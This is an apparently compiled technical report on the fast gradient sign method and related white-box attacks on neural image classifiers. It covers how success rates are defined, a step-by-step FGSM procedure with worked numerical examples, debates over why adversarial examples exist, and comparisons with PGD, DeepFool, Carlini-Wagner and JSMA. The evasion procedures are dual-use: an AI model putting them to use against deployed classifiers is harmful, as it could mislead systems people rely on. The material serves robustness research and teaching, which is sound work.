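# The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and how its success rate compares with constraint-based white-box attacks

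## What an attack on a classifier is and how its success is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into kinds of object or loan applications into accept and reject. Many classifiers are neural networks, and a small, deliberate change to an input can make a network give the wrong label even when a person would see no difference between the two versions. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this kind of attack "evasion" in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One of their examples is a stop sign that a vision system mistakes for a speed-limit sign.

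*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), one of the fastest ways to find such a change. After a single gradient calculation, FGSM shifts every number in the input by the same small amount, each in the direction that increases the classifier's error. Constraint-based methods are slower. They write the network's arithmetic as equations and inequalities, then use a solver to look for an input that satisfies them and gets the wrong label. This more careful search does not always have the higher reported success rate, but the published figures are hard to compare, partly because papers count success differently.

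### Scores, loss and the gradient

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, called features. A 28-by-28-pixel grey-scale picture has 784 of them, one per pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The network passes the features through layers of weighted sums and outputs one score for each class. It labels the input with the highest-scoring class. The raw scores are usually called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1 (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*).

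Suppose a network classifies an image of a handwritten 3 and gives a score of 2.0 to "3", 1.0 to "8" and 0.1 to "5". Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of roughly 66%, 24% and 10%. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, which is 1.0 here. If the margin is below zero, the network has mislabelled the image.

The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network did. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct class. It is about 0.42 in this example and would be 2.3 if that probability fell to 10%. In training, a developer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the input. For the picture of the 3, that gradient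 is a list of 784 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes it efficiently. The attacker then changes the pixel values to increase the loss.

An attack can raise the loss without making the classifier choose a wrong label. At a loss of 0.6, the correct class still has about 55% of the probability, more than all the other classes together, so the classifier still chooses it and the attack counts as a failure.

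### Goals, knowledge and the definition of an adversarial example

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) says that any test of a classifier must begin with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to do.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. With ten classes, any of nine labels counts as a success for an untargeted attack. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so comparing one method's targeted rate with another's untargeted rate favours the second method. Targeted results also depend on which class is chosen as the target, and Carlini and Wagner report them for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest. Targeted attacks may be only modestly harder than untargeted ones on large images. Malekzadeh Goradel,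 Pancino and colleagues (2026) found in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that targeted attacks needed only a little more distortion, and that the gap narrowed as image resolution rose.

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and structure and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker may have only the outputs, or less. FGSM needs white-box access to compute the gradient, and a constraint-based method needs it because the weights appear in the equations. Carlini and colleagues justify assuming this much access by citing an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the adversary knows how it works.

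An adversarial example differs from an ordinary misclassification in that the attacker may change the input only within a set limit. Carlini and colleagues call a changed input x′ a valid adversarial example for an original x if the distance between the two is at most some small number epsilon and the model misclassifies x′. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, also require that a person give both inputs the same label. Experimenters rarely ask a person to check this, and instead pick an epsilon small enough that they can assume the true label has not changed.

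From here on, an adversarial example is an input changed within a stated limit so that a classifier that labelled the original correctly now labels it wrongly. Papers differ on whether the original must be labelled correctly, as Carlini and colleagues note in a footnote. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues set out three definitions. The first counts any input that changes the network's answer, the second any input whose label differs from the original's true class, and the third any input whose label differs from the true class of the changed input. They observe that all three nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the changes are small. But suppose a network already reads a picture of a 3 as an 8. Under the first definition, a small change that makes the network answer "3" counts as an adversarial example, although it corrects a mistake. Under the second, the unchanged picture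 counts. Requiring the original to be labelled correctly excludes both cases.

### Three ways to measure a change

Researchers usually measure the size of a change in one of three ways. L-infinity is the largest change to any single feature. L2 is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L0 is the number of features that changed.

Take a grey image of nine pixels, each with the value 0.5, and brighten it in three different ways.

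| Change | L-infinity | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine pixels by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 9 |
| Four pixels by 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 4 |
| One pixel by 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

The three changes are the same size when measured by L2. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 permits only the change to all nine pixels, and an L0 limit of 1 permits only the change to a single pixel. FGSM uses an L-infinity limit. Its epsilon usually means the largest change allowed to any one feature, with no limit on how many features change. The success rate at "0.3" of a method that alters a few pixels heavily can't be compared with FGSM's at 0.3 unless both figures refer to the same measure.

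The number of pixels also affects the L2 change. Brightening all 784 pixels of the handwritten 3 by 0.1 gives an L-infinity change of 0.1, as it did for the nine-pixel image, but an L2 change of 2.8.

Some differences between papers are only differences in units or counting. An epsilon of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 25 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. For L0, Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once however many of its three channels change, so a program that counts channels can report three times their figure for the same picture. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, found that some adversarial examples stopped working when they rounded the pixel values to what an 8-bit image can store, and they counted an attack as successful only if the rounded image still fooled the model.

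### Success rate and accuracy under attack

The success rate of an attack is the share of correctly classified inputs for which it finds an adversarial example within its limit. Accuracy under attack belongs to the model: it is the share of all inputs that the model still labels correctly once the attack has run. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give the identity that connects the two:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate)

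Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy with no attack. A stronger attack has a higher success rate and leaves the model with a lower accuracy. The success rate and the remaining accuracy add up to 100% only if the model's clean accuracy is 100%, as *RobustBlack* (2024) points out in explaining its preference for success rate. Carlini and Wagner write of "accurate" attacks, and people ask about the accuracy of FGSM when they mean how often it works. In this report, the accuracy of an attack means its success rate.

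Suppose a model labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack turns 200 of those 800 into errors. The attack's success rate is 200 out of 800, or 25%. The model's accuracy under attack is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%, which equals its original accuracy times the fraction of correct labels that the attack left unchanged (0.80 × 0.75). Dividing all errors after the attack by all test images would instead give a "success rate" of 40%, because it also counts the 200 images that the model got wrong before the attack. An attack that changed nothing would score 20% by this method.

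Published definitions can lead to this mistake. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022), on a method for testing neural networks, defines attack success rate as the number of examples misclassified after the attack divided by the total number of benign examples, and that formula, taken as written, has this effect. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) also divides by all samples, but its numerator is the number of successfully perturbed images. If that means only the new errors, the example above gives 20%, which is too low. Lin and colleagues take a percentage of "benign inputs", but their definition doesn't say whether the model had to classify those inputs correctly before the attack. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides by the correctly classified inputs for untargeted attacks and by all inputs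 for targeted ones.

Dividing by the number of correctly classified inputs is the better rule, and it is common well beyond image classifiers. *SoundBreak* (2026), which attacks models that combine sound, video and text, uses it so that the model's own errors do not inflate the rate. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), which compares AI systems that screen content for safety, gives the reason: "a judge cannot be made to miss a case it was already missing".

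The choice of formula matters more for models that make more errors on clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues reported error rates, meaning the share of all test inputs that the model got wrong. Their simplest model, a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM images. For a linear model like this one, the FGSM step can only make an existing error worse, so the success rate follows from the identity and is also about 99%. The distinction hardly matters for a model this accurate, but it matters a great deal for models trained to resist attack, which are often less accurate on clean images as a result. One of the defended models in Dong and colleagues' benchmark labelled only 49.0% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, so the inflated formula would give a 51% success rate even if the images were left unchanged.

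The terminology is also inconsistent. *SAIPAS* (2025) treats "fooling rate", "attack success rate" and Goodfellow and colleagues' "error rate" as the same quantity, defined over correctly classified inputs only, but the error rates in Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 paper cover the whole test set.

Even a correctly computed success rate is only a lower bound on the share of images that have an adversarial example within the attack's limits, because a stronger attack may succeed where this one failed. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) explains that accuracy measured with any particular attack can only overestimate robust accuracy, which is the share of images for which no adversarial example exists. Computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, according to *RobustBlack*, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.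 Given enough time, a complete search can settle the question for a given image by either finding an adversarial example or proving that there is none.

### Two meanings of "constraint-based"

In one sense of "constraint-based attack", the constraints describe the network. Huang and colleagues' survey of neural network verification describes methods that turn the whole network into a set of constraints and pass it to a solver. Each hidden unit in a typical network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies the ReLU function, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The weights are known, so each unit adds a constraint that ties its output to the outputs of the previous layer. To turn this description into an attack, two more constraints require each pixel to stay within epsilon of its original value and some wrong class to score higher than the right one.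 The solver then searches for pixel values of the changed image that satisfy all the constraints.

In the other sense, the constraints describe the data. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) uses loan applications in which a formula ties the monthly instalment to the amount, the interest rate and the term. Changing only the amount produces an application that could not exist. In the paper's malware data, the sum of certain yes-or-no features that record imported functions cannot exceed the total number of imports. An attack that ignores such rules can look far more successful than it is. When Simonetto and colleagues ran projected gradient descent (PGD), a many-step relative of FGSM, on a neural network that detects botnet traffic, it changed the network's classification for 100% of the original records,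 but none of the altered records obeyed the rules.

An attack can obey constraints on the data without solving constraints that describe the network. Simonetto and colleagues propose two such attacks. One follows gradients with a penalty for broken rules, and the other is a genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects candidate inputs. Neither writes the network as equations. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) similarly extracts rules from data and then adapts an existing attack to respect them. From here on, "constraint-based method" means one that solves constraints describing the network, and "domain rules" means conditions on the data.

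FGSM also has a constraint. Goodfellow and colleagues derive it as the best change under a "max-norm" (L-infinity) limit, epsilon, and Dong and colleagues classify it as a "constrained" attack, unlike attacks that look for the smallest change that works. *CGDTest* (2023) writes the same kind of limit as a logical formula, joined with the condition that the label must change, and then converts the formula into a loss for gradient descent to minimise. Lin and colleagues' Constrained Gradient Descent is also a gradient attack, with a penalty for exceeding epsilon.

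FGSM and the solver methods both work under constraints, but they search differently. FGSM computes one gradient and returns one candidate, whether or not the classifier misclassifies it. A solver can rule out whole regions of inputs at a time, but only within its search set, which is the set of changed inputs it is allowed to return for a given original. That set may be much smaller than the one epsilon permits.

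## How to generate an adversarial example with FGSM

A neural network's loss is a complicated function of its input, so it is hard to find the input within epsilon of an original that maximizes the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues designed FGSM to avoid this search by using a linear approximation of the loss around the original input. Simple algebra then gives the change within epsilon that maximizes the approximation.

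### Why the answer is the sign of the gradient

Call the original input x and the change δ, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Each has one entry per feature. For a small change, the first-order Taylor expansion gives

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The first term on the right is fixed, so the attacker has to make the remaining sum as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −epsilon and +epsilon. The limit applies to each feature separately and no term depends on any other, so the attacker can choose the changes one at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +epsilon. If gᵢ is negative, it is −epsilon. If gᵢ is zero, the feature has no effect on the approximation, and the sign function returns zero and leaves it alone. Together these choices give the FGSM formula:

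x′ = x + epsilon × sign(g)

The predicted rise in the loss is epsilon times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries. FGSM moves a pixel with a tiny gradient as far as a pixel with a large one, because under an L-infinity limit, moving one pixel doesn't reduce how far the others can move. Under an L2 limit it would, and the best change would be proportional to the gradient.

Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021) object in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* that taking the sign turns the step away from the direction in which the loss rises fastest. In their two-feature example, the gradient (0.5, 0.1) and its sign (1, 1) point 33.7 degrees apart. They propose using a rescaled gradient instead, and show that it raises the loss at least as much as the sign does as long as no feature reaches its limit. That condition can hold early in an attack that takes many small steps. But FGSM uses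 all of epsilon in one step, so the sign is still the best choice under the straight-line approximation.

The formula sometimes appears in print without the sign function. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018), which documents a widely used software package of attacks, gives the update as x plus epsilon times the gradient. Taken literally, this is a different attack, because the size of the change would depend on the scale of the gradient and epsilon would no longer limit the change to any feature.

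### The procedure

To attack one labelled input:

1. Run the network on the input and check that it gives the correct label. If it does not, skip the input.
2. Compute the loss from the network's output and the true label.
3. Backpropagate the loss to the input, which gives one gradient entry per feature.
4. Replace each gradient entry with its sign: +1, −1 or 0.
5. Multiply the signs by epsilon and add the result to the input.
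6. Clip each feature to its valid range. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel that the step moved from 0.95 to 1.15 goes back to 1.
7. Run the network on the changed input. If the label is now wrong, the attack has succeeded.

The attack takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The gradient does not depend on epsilon, so trying another epsilon requires only one more forward pass.

The original formula has no clipping step, and Papernot and colleagues' library makes clipping optional. Most pixels in an image of a handwritten digit are background, with a value of 0. If FGSM darkens one of these pixels, its value becomes negative, which image files can't store, and clipping resets it to 0. A clipped attack is therefore often weaker than an unclipped one with the same epsilon.

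In a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss as if the target class were the correct one, then subtracts epsilon times the sign of its gradient instead of adding it. This lowers the loss for the target class and so raises its probability. With two classes, the targeted and untargeted steps are identical.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried something similar in an appendix, starting from random noise instead of photographs. They took a single gradient step towards a chosen class on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. The step worked 75.3% of the time on average across the classes. It always worked for frogs and trucks, but only 24.7% of the time for airplanes. These are not success rates in the sense used here, because noise has no correct label. They also warn that the rate may be lower on datasets with more classes, because a step towards one class can also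 raise the score of another.

### A worked example with four features

The steps are easiest to follow with logistic regression. This classifier computes a score, which is a weighted sum of the features, and predicts the positive class if the score is above zero. Suppose the weights are 2, −1, 3 and −2, there is no added constant, every feature is 0.5, and the true class is positive. The score is 1.0. The logistic function converts this score to a 73% probability of the positive class, so the loss is 0.31.

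The gradient of the loss with respect to each feature is the weight times −0.27, where 0.27 is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. With an epsilon of 0.2, FGSM makes these changes:

| Weight | Original value | Loss gradient | Change | New value | Share of score before | Share of score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.54 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| −1 | 0.5 | +0.27 | +0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
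| 3 | 0.5 | −0.81 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| −2 | 0.5 | +0.54 | +0.2 | 0.7 | −1.0 | −1.4 |

The score falls by 0.2 times the sum of the absolute weights, or 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. This takes it from 1.0 to −0.6, so the label flips. Changing only the feature with the largest absolute weight by 0.2 would lower the score by 0.6, to 0.4, and the label would stay correct. The smallest epsilon that brings the score to zero is the original score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, here 1.0 / 8 = 0.125.

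The straight-line approximation underestimates the loss after the step, predicting 0.74 when the true loss is 1.04. The attack is still the best possible one within its limit, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out for logistic regression in general. The score is exactly linear in the features, and the loss always rises as the score falls, so the change that lowers the score most also raises the loss most.

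The same example shows why FGSM uses the sign of the gradient instead of the rescaled gradient. A step along the gradient with the same L2 length as the FGSM step would lower the score by 1.70, slightly more than the 1.6 from FGSM. But it would change the third feature by 0.28, which exceeds the limit of 0.2. With that change cut to 0.2, the step would lower the score by only 1.45.

The change in the score grows with the number of features. Goodfellow and colleagues write it as epsilon × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of features. In the example this is 0.2 × 2 × 4 = 1.6. For a picture with 784 pixels and the same average weight, an epsilon of about 0.001 lowers the score by the same amount. This epsilon is roughly a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. If the picture's score also starts at 1.0, the label flips although no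 pixel has visibly changed. If each pixel instead moved up or down by epsilon at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the typical change in the score would be about 28 times smaller (the square root of 784 is 28).

### The results from 2014

Before FGSM, researchers found adversarial examples with box-constrained L-BFGS, a much slower optimisation method. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that one quick step could produce them for several kinds of model. Most of their tests used MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits.

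| Model | Data | Epsilon | Error rate on FGSM images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% |
| Twelve maxout networks averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% |
| Multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% |
| Shallow radial basis function (RBF) network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% |

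The softmax classifier has a single layer of weighted sums. A maxout network has hidden layers in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. The Boltzmann machine learns to model the images as well as classify them, and some researchers had expected this to protect it against adversarial examples. An RBF network assigns a class high probability only when the input is close to a learned centre.

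The average confidence in wrong MNIST labels was 97.6% for the maxout network and 79.3% for the softmax classifier. The RBF network misclassified more than half of the images, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%.

These figures are error rates, not success rates, but for MNIST the difference is small. If a maxout network has the paper's baseline error rate of 0.94% on clean images and an error rate of 89.4% under attack, the attack's success rate is between 89.3% and 90.2%, depending on how many of the network's original mistakes the attack corrected. The difference can be larger on CIFAR-10, a harder dataset.

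All of these models had ordinary training and no defence. The numbers are historical and do not predict how often FGSM succeeds against a network trained on adversarial examples.

### What epsilon means and how to choose it

An epsilon of 0.25 on MNIST is a quarter of the full brightness range, or about 64 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this large value by noting that MNIST digits are almost black and white, so each pixel roughly means "ink" or "no ink". People can still read the altered digits easily. A change of that size would be easy to see in a photograph.

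"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses 0.007 as its smallest epsilon, which was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, gave to an ImageNet photograph. The paper uses this value because it matches the smallest brightness step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts pixels to real numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1 that step would be 1/255, or about 0.004, so GoogLeNet's inputs must cover a range nearly twice as wide. The paper uses the L-infinity limit for the same reason. A camera or an 8-bit file discards any difference smaller than one step, so a sensible classifier should not react to changes below that size in any pixel, however many pixels change.

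Many networks standardise their inputs by subtracting the mean pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation. An epsilon chosen on the original pixel scale must be divided by the same standard deviation. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, the most common L-infinity limit for CIFAR images today is 8/255. If the standard deviation is 0.25, this epsilon becomes about 0.125 on the standardised scale. An experimenter who adds 8/255 directly to the standardised pixels changes the original image by only 2/255, and so reports a success rate for an epsilon four times larger than the one the attack used.

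The 2014 result on CIFAR-10 used an epsilon of 0.1 on preprocessed images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so epsilon was about a fifth of a standard deviation. Comparing this result with a modern one at 8/255 requires knowing how the preprocessing changed the pixel values.

Whitening is a harder case because it combines pixels into new features, which it rescales so that all vary by the same amount. An L-infinity limit on these features does not directly limit the change to any individual pixel. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s after whitening the images. It misclassified only 1.5% of clean test digits, yet the pixel distance from a digit to an adversarial example was around 10⁻¹⁸. Whitening had magnified directions in which the images hardly varied, including some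 that contained only rounding error, and the classifier had put most of its weight on them.

Papernot and colleagues ask anyone who publishes a result to report the library version, the attack's settings and the preprocessing. They also explain that a larger epsilon makes misclassification more likely but makes the change easier for a person to notice. A very large step can also overshoot the region that gives a wrong label. Tanay and Griffin point out that L-infinity is a crude guide to what people notice, since it gives the same size to a change in one corner pixel and to the same change across the whole picture. They also describe a practice of raising epsilon until 99% of the data is misclassified, and ask at what point the resulting images should stop counting as adversarial. An experimenter can avoid that problem by fixing epsilon in advance, at a size that leaves the true label beyond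 doubt, and by also reporting the success rate at several smaller values.

### The claim that networks are too linear

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, and offered FGSM as evidence. Earlier researchers had attributed this vulnerability to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, which might leave tiny pockets of wrong labels scattered among the right ones. Developers choose ReLU and maxout units because they behave almost linearly and are easy to train. If a network is close to linear, many tiny changes to its input should add up to a large change in its output, as in the 784-pixel example.

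Goodfellow and colleagues' main evidence that linearity causes adversarial examples was the success of FGSM, which relies on a linear approximation. They also moved one image of a 4 along the FGSM direction by varying epsilon. The scores of the ten classes changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels held over a wide range of epsilon, which does not fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. Different models also made the same errors. When a maxout network and a softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues took this to suggest that maxout networks learn something close to a linear classifier, though they accepted that linearity did not explain every mistake.

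Tanay and Griffin first objected to the argument from dimension. They wrote that the effect of an FGSM step grows with the number of pixels, but so does the original score. If the four-feature example is copied 196 times to fill 784 pixels, FGSM with an epsilon of 0.2 lowers the score by 313.6 instead of 1.6. But the original score rises by the same factor, from 1.0 to 196, so the smallest epsilon that brings it to zero is still 0.125.

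One experiment tested whether a higher input dimension makes a linear classifier easier to fool. It used MNIST images of 3s and 7s, enlarged from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 with a little noise added. The classifier had a 2.7% error rate on clean images at either size. Causing 99% of the digits to be misclassified took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly over the pixels, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having about 50 times as many pixels did not make the classifier easier to fool. Enlarging an image mostly repeats existing information, so the experiment is a fair test of dimension alone but weaker evidence about larger images with new detail.

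They also objected that a linear classifier need not have adversarial examples. They built 100-by-100 images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight all the pixels in the right half equally. Any change that moved an image to the classifier's boundary turned the right half grey, and a person would also place such an image between the two classes.

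Tanay and Griffin proposed that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between classes runs very close to the data. A boundary can tilt along directions in which the training images hardly vary and still separate them well, but a small step in one of those directions then carries an image across. They produced this effect by weakening regularisation, the penalty that discourages a classifier from fitting its training data too closely. In a version of the toy problem with 5% corrupted images, the unregularised classifier fitted all the training data and became easy to fool with changes that people could barely see. The classifier was linear with or without regularisation, so linearity could not explain the difference. They hypothesised that the idea extends to deep networks, but tested only linear models.

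### How linear the path is

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the assumption directly on neural networks in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A ReLU network's scores before softmax are exactly linear in its input as long as its activation pattern (which units are on and which are off) stays the same. Each change in the pattern starts a new linear region. Their algorithm, ExactLine, finds every point at which a straight path between two inputs enters a new region.

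They ran it on paths from images to FGSM versions that the network classified differently. The paths crossed many regions, whereas each would stay within one if the strict form of the linear explanation were right. On one of the two image datasets in the study, normally trained networks had a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance in the FGSM direction as in a random direction, but for a quarter of the images the ratio was 0.99 or less.

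Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that the theory does not need strict linearity. Crossing many linear regions would matter little if the gradient were nearly the same in all of them, so they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the path. The average difference was over 250%, too large for the original gradient to describe the whole path well. They also found that networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer linear regions for the same change in input, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that blames vulnerability on too much linearity.

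FGSM still fooled the network on every path measured. It can work even when its linear approximation of the loss is poor, because the gradient does not have to stay constant. The loss only has to rise enough over the whole path, and it can fall along parts of it.

Some evidence suggests that classifiers are roughly linear over short distances. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reproduces plots of the area around randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, where the border between the right label and the wrong ones looks approximately straight. Each plot is a flat slice through a 3,072-dimensional space and shows only where the label changes, so the scores can still curve considerably on either side of the border.

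### What survives of the linear explanation

The argument that many small changes add up holds when the contributions to the original score largely cancel. Suppose each of 784 weights has a size of 2 but a random sign, and every pixel is 0.5. The typical score is then about 28 above or below zero. FGSM changes every pixel so that all the changes move the score in the same direction, and an epsilon of about 0.018 is enough to flip the label. With four features instead of 784, the typical epsilon needed would be 0.25, so more dimensions do make the classifier easier to fool here, unlike in the case of the copied weights.

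*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and random weights. With high probability, the size of such a network's output and the length of its gradient are both about 1, and the gradient hardly changes over distances much smaller than the length of the input. A step of length about 1 along the gradient therefore flips the sign of the output. The input has length √d, where d is the number of features, so the relative change is about 1/√d, which is 3.6% for an MNIST digit and about 0.26% for a colour photograph with 150,528 values. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reached the same scale for random networks with more layers, provided that each layer is narrower than the one before, though its proof uses many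 small steps instead of one.

Bubeck and colleagues call their theorem a theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis, but it applies only to random networks and to steps that use the gradient itself rather than its sign, measured in L2. The weights of trained networks are far from random, and they note that some trained networks resist single-step attacks.

Later surveys treat linearity as one of several possible explanations for adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) found no universally accepted hypothesis. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) accepted Tanay and Griffin's point that the linear explanation does not hold for all linear classifiers, but cited newer evidence that linearity plays some part.

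In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer a competing explanation in which small effects add up inside the network. A network can represent more concepts than it has units by letting their representations overlap, which is called superposition. Activating one concept then slightly activates others. In their account, an attacker can change many overlapping concepts at once, each by a negligible amount, until their combined effect on the target is large. In small models that represented 100 features with 20 hidden units, more overlap went with greater vulnerability to a one-step gradient attack. For ResNet18, a full-sized image classifier, they could measure overlap only indirectly and could not alter it to test whether it caused the vulnerability. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also attributes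 adversarial examples to this overlap.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* reports that there was still no consensus in March 2026 on why adversarial examples exist, and proposes a geometric explanation. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the images that it confidently assigns to any one class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of that class occupy about 20. A set that large comes close to almost every other image. The paper also notes that attacks that take many gradient steps succeed more often than FGSM, which is a problem for the linear explanation. If the loss rose linearly all the way to the perturbation limit, FGSM's single full step would already reach the worst point, and further steps would gain nothing.

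## How FGSM compares with other gradient-based attacks

With white-box access, an attack that recomputes the gradient at each step almost always has a higher success rate than FGSM, often close to 100%. FGSM is much faster, though, and its examples sometimes fool other models more often than those of a stronger attack.

### What each attack looks for

Some attacks, including FGSM, fix epsilon in advance and try to raise the loss as much as possible within that limit. Others search for the smallest change that flips the label, so their success rates mean little unless the size of the changes is also reported.

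| Attack | What it looks for | Usual measure | Work per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Highest loss within epsilon, by a linear approximation | L-infinity | One gradient |
| Iterative FGSM, PGD | Highest loss within epsilon | L-infinity or L2 | One gradient per step, often 10 to 100 steps |
| Box-constrained L-BFGS | Smallest change that gives a chosen label | L2 | Many gradients, over several runs |
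| DeepFool | Nearest boundary between classes | L2 | A few rounds, with gradients for several classes in each |
| Carlini-Wagner | Smallest change that gives a chosen label | L2, L0 or L-infinity | Often thousands of gradients |
| JSMA | Few changed features | L0 | Gradients of all class scores at every step |
| AutoAttack | Any success by four attacks | L-infinity or L2 | Hundreds of gradients or more if the image resists |

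Box-constrained L-BFGS minimises a weighted sum of the size of the change to an image and the loss for a chosen target class, while keeping every pixel in its valid range (the "box"). The attacker reruns it with different weights to find the smallest change that still makes the network predict that class. Goodfellow and colleagues say it finds adversarial examples reliably, but its heavy computation had made it hard to experiment with training networks on those examples.

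Iterative FGSM (I-FGSM) takes several small FGSM steps, often ten steps of a tenth of epsilon each, and computes a new gradient before each one. After every step it clips any feature that has moved more than epsilon from its original value. PGD is nearly the same attack with a random starting point. Textbook projected gradient descent would step along the gradient itself instead of its sign. *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) explains that this works badly here because the gradient near the original image is so small that an ordinary step barely changes the image, while a much longer step soon leaves the permitted region and then stalls at its edge. MI-FGSM adds momentum to I-FGSM, so each step follows a running total of past gradients and the attack is less likely to get stuck at a poor local maximum.

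DeepFool replaces the network's scores with linear approximations, finds the nearest boundary between the current class and any other, and moves the input there, repeating until the label changes. For the four-feature logistic regression in the previous section, one round finds the nearest boundary point exactly. DeepFool would change the features by about −0.11, +0.06, −0.17 and +0.11, an L2 change of 0.236. The smallest FGSM step that reaches the same boundary changes every feature by 0.125, an L2 change of 0.25. DeepFool's change is smaller in L2 but larger in L-infinity, so an L-infinity limit of 0.15 would allow the FGSM change but not DeepFool's.

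The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the change plus a penalty for not reaching the target class. The penalty is the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score, or zero once the target's score is highest. The penalty uses the raw scores before softmax, so its gradient does not shrink when the network is very confident. The L0 version runs the L2 attack repeatedly and, after each run, stops changing the features that contributed least.

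The Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA) also changes only some features. The Jacobian is the table of gradients of every class score with respect to every feature. JSMA discards any feature whose increase would lower the target class's score or raise the total of the other scores. For each remaining feature, it multiplies the rate at which the target's score rises by the rate at which the total of the others falls. It then increases the feature with the largest product and recomputes the Jacobian. A more effective version picks features in pairs.

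Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, measured how long this extra searching takes. The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack took about an hour and a half on a graphics processor to turn one CIFAR-10 image into nine targeted adversarial examples, while their improved versions of JSMA took 100 seconds. The Carlini-Wagner attack did better, with a success rate of 99.89% on 100 images and an average of 25 changed features. The best JSMA variant reached 96.96% on the test set and changed 37, under a limit of 3.7% of the features.

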